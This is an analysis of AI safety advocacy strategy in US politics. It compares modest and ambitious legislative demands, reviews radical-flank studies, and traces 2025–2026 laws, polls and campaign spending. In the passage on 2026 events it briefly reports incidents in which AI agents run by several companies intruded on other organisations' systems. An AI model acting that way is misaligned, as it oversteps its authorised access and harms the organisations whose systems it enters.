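In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Supporters of this approach usually give practical reasons. A congressional aide who covers a dozen subjects can't check every claim about AI, so the aide has to judge a group partly by whether it seems reasonable and whether others agree with it. A group that asks for a worldwide halt at its first meeting may not be given another meeting. Even a small law can reduce how much the next one has to add, as when Illinois legislators added an audit to duties that California and New York had already adopted.

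Broad agreement can be valuable even when the proposals are modest. *Frontier AI Regulation* was written by researchers from universities, AI companies and nonprofits. In 2023, one co-author replied to a critic who found its proposals too weak. The co-author accepted that they weren't ambitious, but thought it significant that such a mixed group had agreed on them.

An extreme demand may also hurt allies who never made it. Some people who work on AI safety think this happened after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued in TIME in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* criticises donors and groups that back unsound ideas as a tactic, though it accepts campaigning for ideas that are merely unpopular.

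A backlash came in 2026. The Trump administration attacked effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, for promoting AI "doom", according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). In October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) claimed that a network of campaign committees, charities and research groups had planned the push for a government-mandated slowdown.

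It is less clear that ambitious demands caused the backlash. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were spreading the attacks, though he accepts that well-funded groups are also spreading warnings about AI. Johnston runs The Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, so he is on one side of this dispute. But trade associations opposed SB 53 to the end, even after its sponsor dropped liability and audits, so asking for less may not spare a group from industry opposition.

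### The case for asking for more

The belief that a bill can't pass may be the main thing stopping it. Suppose eight Republican senators would vote for an emergency power to block dangerous models, but each will say so only after three colleagues have. Nobody speaks first, so the bill seems to have no Republican support and its sponsor gives up. If advocates persuade three of the eight to speak anyway, the other five will follow. The bill will then have eight Republican votes, and Democrats will need four in 2027.

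An ambitious opening demand may also lead to a stronger final compromise, as the strict first version of New York's RAISE Act probably did. But that approach relied on Governor Hochul's power to negotiate changes as a condition of signing, which Governor Newsom didn't have with SB 1047.

The argument from readiness depends less on bargaining. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious AI incident in the next two years. Suppose also that, after an incident, Congress would have a 40% chance of passing a strict law if a detailed text already existed, and a 20% chance if it had to draft one first. Writing the text now would then add 0.30 × (0.40 − 0.20), or six percentage points, to the law's chances, even if it persuaded no legislator before the incident.

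Some advocates think the danger itself justifies asking for more. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, writes that "the stakes of overregulation are minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating here". She also doubts that getting the public involved is very dangerous. In *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026), who ran Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and advises the campaign group Guardrails Alliance, wants the AI safety movement to build political power with the methods of the populist left. The adviser warns that "we should not expect either frontier lab to be our ally" once a law would seriously limit the companies' power. If that is right, a sponsor who weakens a bill to win a developer's support may not keep that support.

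Gilabert's example of workers planning a strike helps explain why people who agree on each demand's chances can still disagree about what to ask for. The workers can demand a 10% raise, which they will very probably get, or 20%, which they probably won't. If they are desperately poor, they should settle for 10%, because they can't afford to end up with nothing, but more comfortable workers can more easily justify the gamble. Similarly, an advocate who thinks a transparency law would prevent much of the harm from AI has reason to settle for it, while one who thinks it would prevent almost none has little to lose by demanding a halt.

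Amodei's position became more ambitious during 2026. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions were moving. That month, Anthropic proposed letting the government block releases. By December, according to the technology commentator Parekh (2026) in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Amodei wanted a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. A person can thus support modest laws one year and strict ones the next without changing their mind about strategy, if they think the technology or the politics has changed.

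### Were proposals or political will scarcer?

In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in an online discussion that AI governance mainly lacked "good concrete proposals". His evidence was that public concern had just surged, and the best that people worried about AI had done with it was ask for a six-month pause, which he considered deeply flawed. He expected public support to grow by default as companies released more powerful systems.

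Another participant thought that both were scarce but was more excited about building political support. In this participant's view, an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, for example, was already concrete enough to campaign for, since many laws leave the details to regulators. Much of the detailed work, the participant thought, happens after politicians become interested, with help from people who have written laws before.

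Ngo's forecast about support fits 2026 fairly well, because much of the political interest followed new models and incidents. His view of what was missing fits less well, because by December Congress had three proposals for letting the government block a release (two of them still outlines or drafts), but none had a clear path past the Senate's 60-vote rule and the president. Detailed drafting could still help, since some opponents object to particular clauses.

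### What radical groups do for moderate ones

A movement's "radical flank" is the part with more extreme aims or methods than the rest. It could help moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by association. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities in two online experiments, one about animal rights (1,116 people) and one about climate change (1,656).

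Each participant read about one group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description never changed. The researchers randomly varied the first group's aims and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

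| Average rating of the moderate group | First group peaceful | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it, climate (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The moderate group's gains in support were statistically significant but small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. People saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. Radical tactics also reduced support for the group that used them. In the animal rights experiment, that group's support fell from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times as much as the moderate group gained.

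Radical aims alone had no significant effect on support for the moderate group. This is the most relevant result for AI policy because AI groups mostly disagree about aims rather than about tactics such as property damage. These experiments therefore give little reason to think that a peaceful campaign for a ban makes an audit bill more popular. The six experiments on extreme policy proposals suggest that it might, perhaps because participants compared policies rather than groups.

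Simpson and colleagues warn that their design favored a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. They also expect the benefit to shrink or reverse if opponents convince the public that radicals and moderates are one group. Wang tries to do something similar for AI in an article that presents research nonprofits, advocacy groups and campaign committees as a single network.

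Other studies give mixed results:

- In three experiments, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* found that tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property reduced support for the cause.
- Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, ran one experiment in Britain with 485 people and one in the United States with 455. In the first, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the second, it only lowered support for the radicals.
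- Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The survey had no randomly chosen comparison group, so it is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment.

None of these studies was about AI, and all of them measured public opinion. Legislators might react differently, especially if the moderate group is asking them for a meeting.

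### How much did advocates change?

In Pew's surveys, Americans' concern about AI jumped in 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, and was no higher in June 2026, even though advocacy campaigns had grown. This suggests that campaigning did not make Americans much more worried about AI. Advocates may have made concern more intense or turned it into political pressure, but Pew's question doesn't measure either.

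Events in 2026 mattered more than any campaign, at least for the timing. In June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). In September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Such calls followed several incidents in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems, according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026). President Trump rejected a slowdown, although 55% to 77% of adults in five national polls thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

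| Change | What probably set it off | What advocates contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Senate interest in licensing, 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Warnings and a public call for a pause |
| Defeat of the ten-year moratorium, July 2025 | Republican leaders' attempt to block state laws | Organised opposition from several directions |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Newsom's search for a milder law after his veto | Help with the text and the negotiations |
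| Restrictions on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | The models' hacking abilities and weak safeguards | Little that is visible |
| Proposals to let the government block releases, late 2026 | Incidents, then the midterms | Earlier proposals and campaign money |

The best evidence for advocates' influence comes from 2025, because the moratorium's defeat and SB 53 both came before Mythos and the incidents of 2026. In both cases, state officials and legislators also wanted the result for their own reasons. For 2026, capabilities and incidents better explain why politicians acted when they did, while advocates probably had more influence over what the bills contained.

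The two are hard to separate completely. Many people at the leading developers have long worried about AI risk, and Amodei's call to slow down was itself advocacy. Incidents also don't produce laws by themselves. At the end of September, *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) described governments as mostly debating, drafting and waiting.

The election results are no easier to attribute to advocacy. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $44.4 million in spending by AI safety and populist super PACs, against $27.9 million by groups that favor light regulation. All eleven candidates targeted by two of the populist groups lost, but Democrats did well in general that year. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear, even though their organisation, the Center for AI Safety, wants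 stronger rules.

Advocates may have done more to reduce the threat of industry money. Leading the Future, a super PAC that had set out to discourage regulation, reported no new donations in the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Legislators have less to fear from sponsoring a bill if they know that pro-safety PACs can also pay for advertisements.

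### Who could change it, at what cost and by when?

*Making sense of feasibility constraints* argues that an account of constraints should take the perspective of the person who has to act. An analyst can do this by asking of each constraint who could change it, what that would cost and how soon it could happen. For the revised FRONTIER Act, with the end of 2027 as the deadline, the answers might be:

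| Constraint | Who could change it | Cost | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current Congress ends | Nobody, but sponsors can reintroduce the bill | A few weeks | January 2027 |
| Democrats need four Republican senators | The sponsors, perhaps by limiting some state laws | Support from unions and some safety groups | Spring 2027 |
| Trump may veto the bill | Trump, or leaders who attach it to the defence bill | Concessions to the White House or to Republican negotiators | Late 2027 for the defence bill |
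| CAISI has too few testers | Congress, through its annual funding | Perhaps $84 million to $100 million a year | October 2027 |
| Democrats hold too few seats to override a veto alone | Voters | Another election campaign | January 2029 |

Advocates cannot change the last constraint before this deadline. The others are soft, but a group may not have the resources to work on all of them. Wiens makes a similar point about limited resources. Silva (2019) replies in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* that different people have different resources. For example, a small campaign group may need a year to win one senator's vote, while the senator only has to cast it.

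The bill's estimated chances were 25% in Congress and 35% with the president, or about 9% overall. Raising the chance in Congress to 35% would bring the total to about 12%, and raising the chance with the president to 50% would bring it to about 12.5%. These gains are so close that a group that can pay for only one campaign should choose the cheaper one, or the one that can start sooner. If Trump's advisers won't meet the group and nobody else can say what would change his mind, it should treat the 35% as fixed for 2027 and work on the Senate. The president's position is much less of a constraint on a bill meant to pass by 2030, because someone else will hold the office from January 2029.
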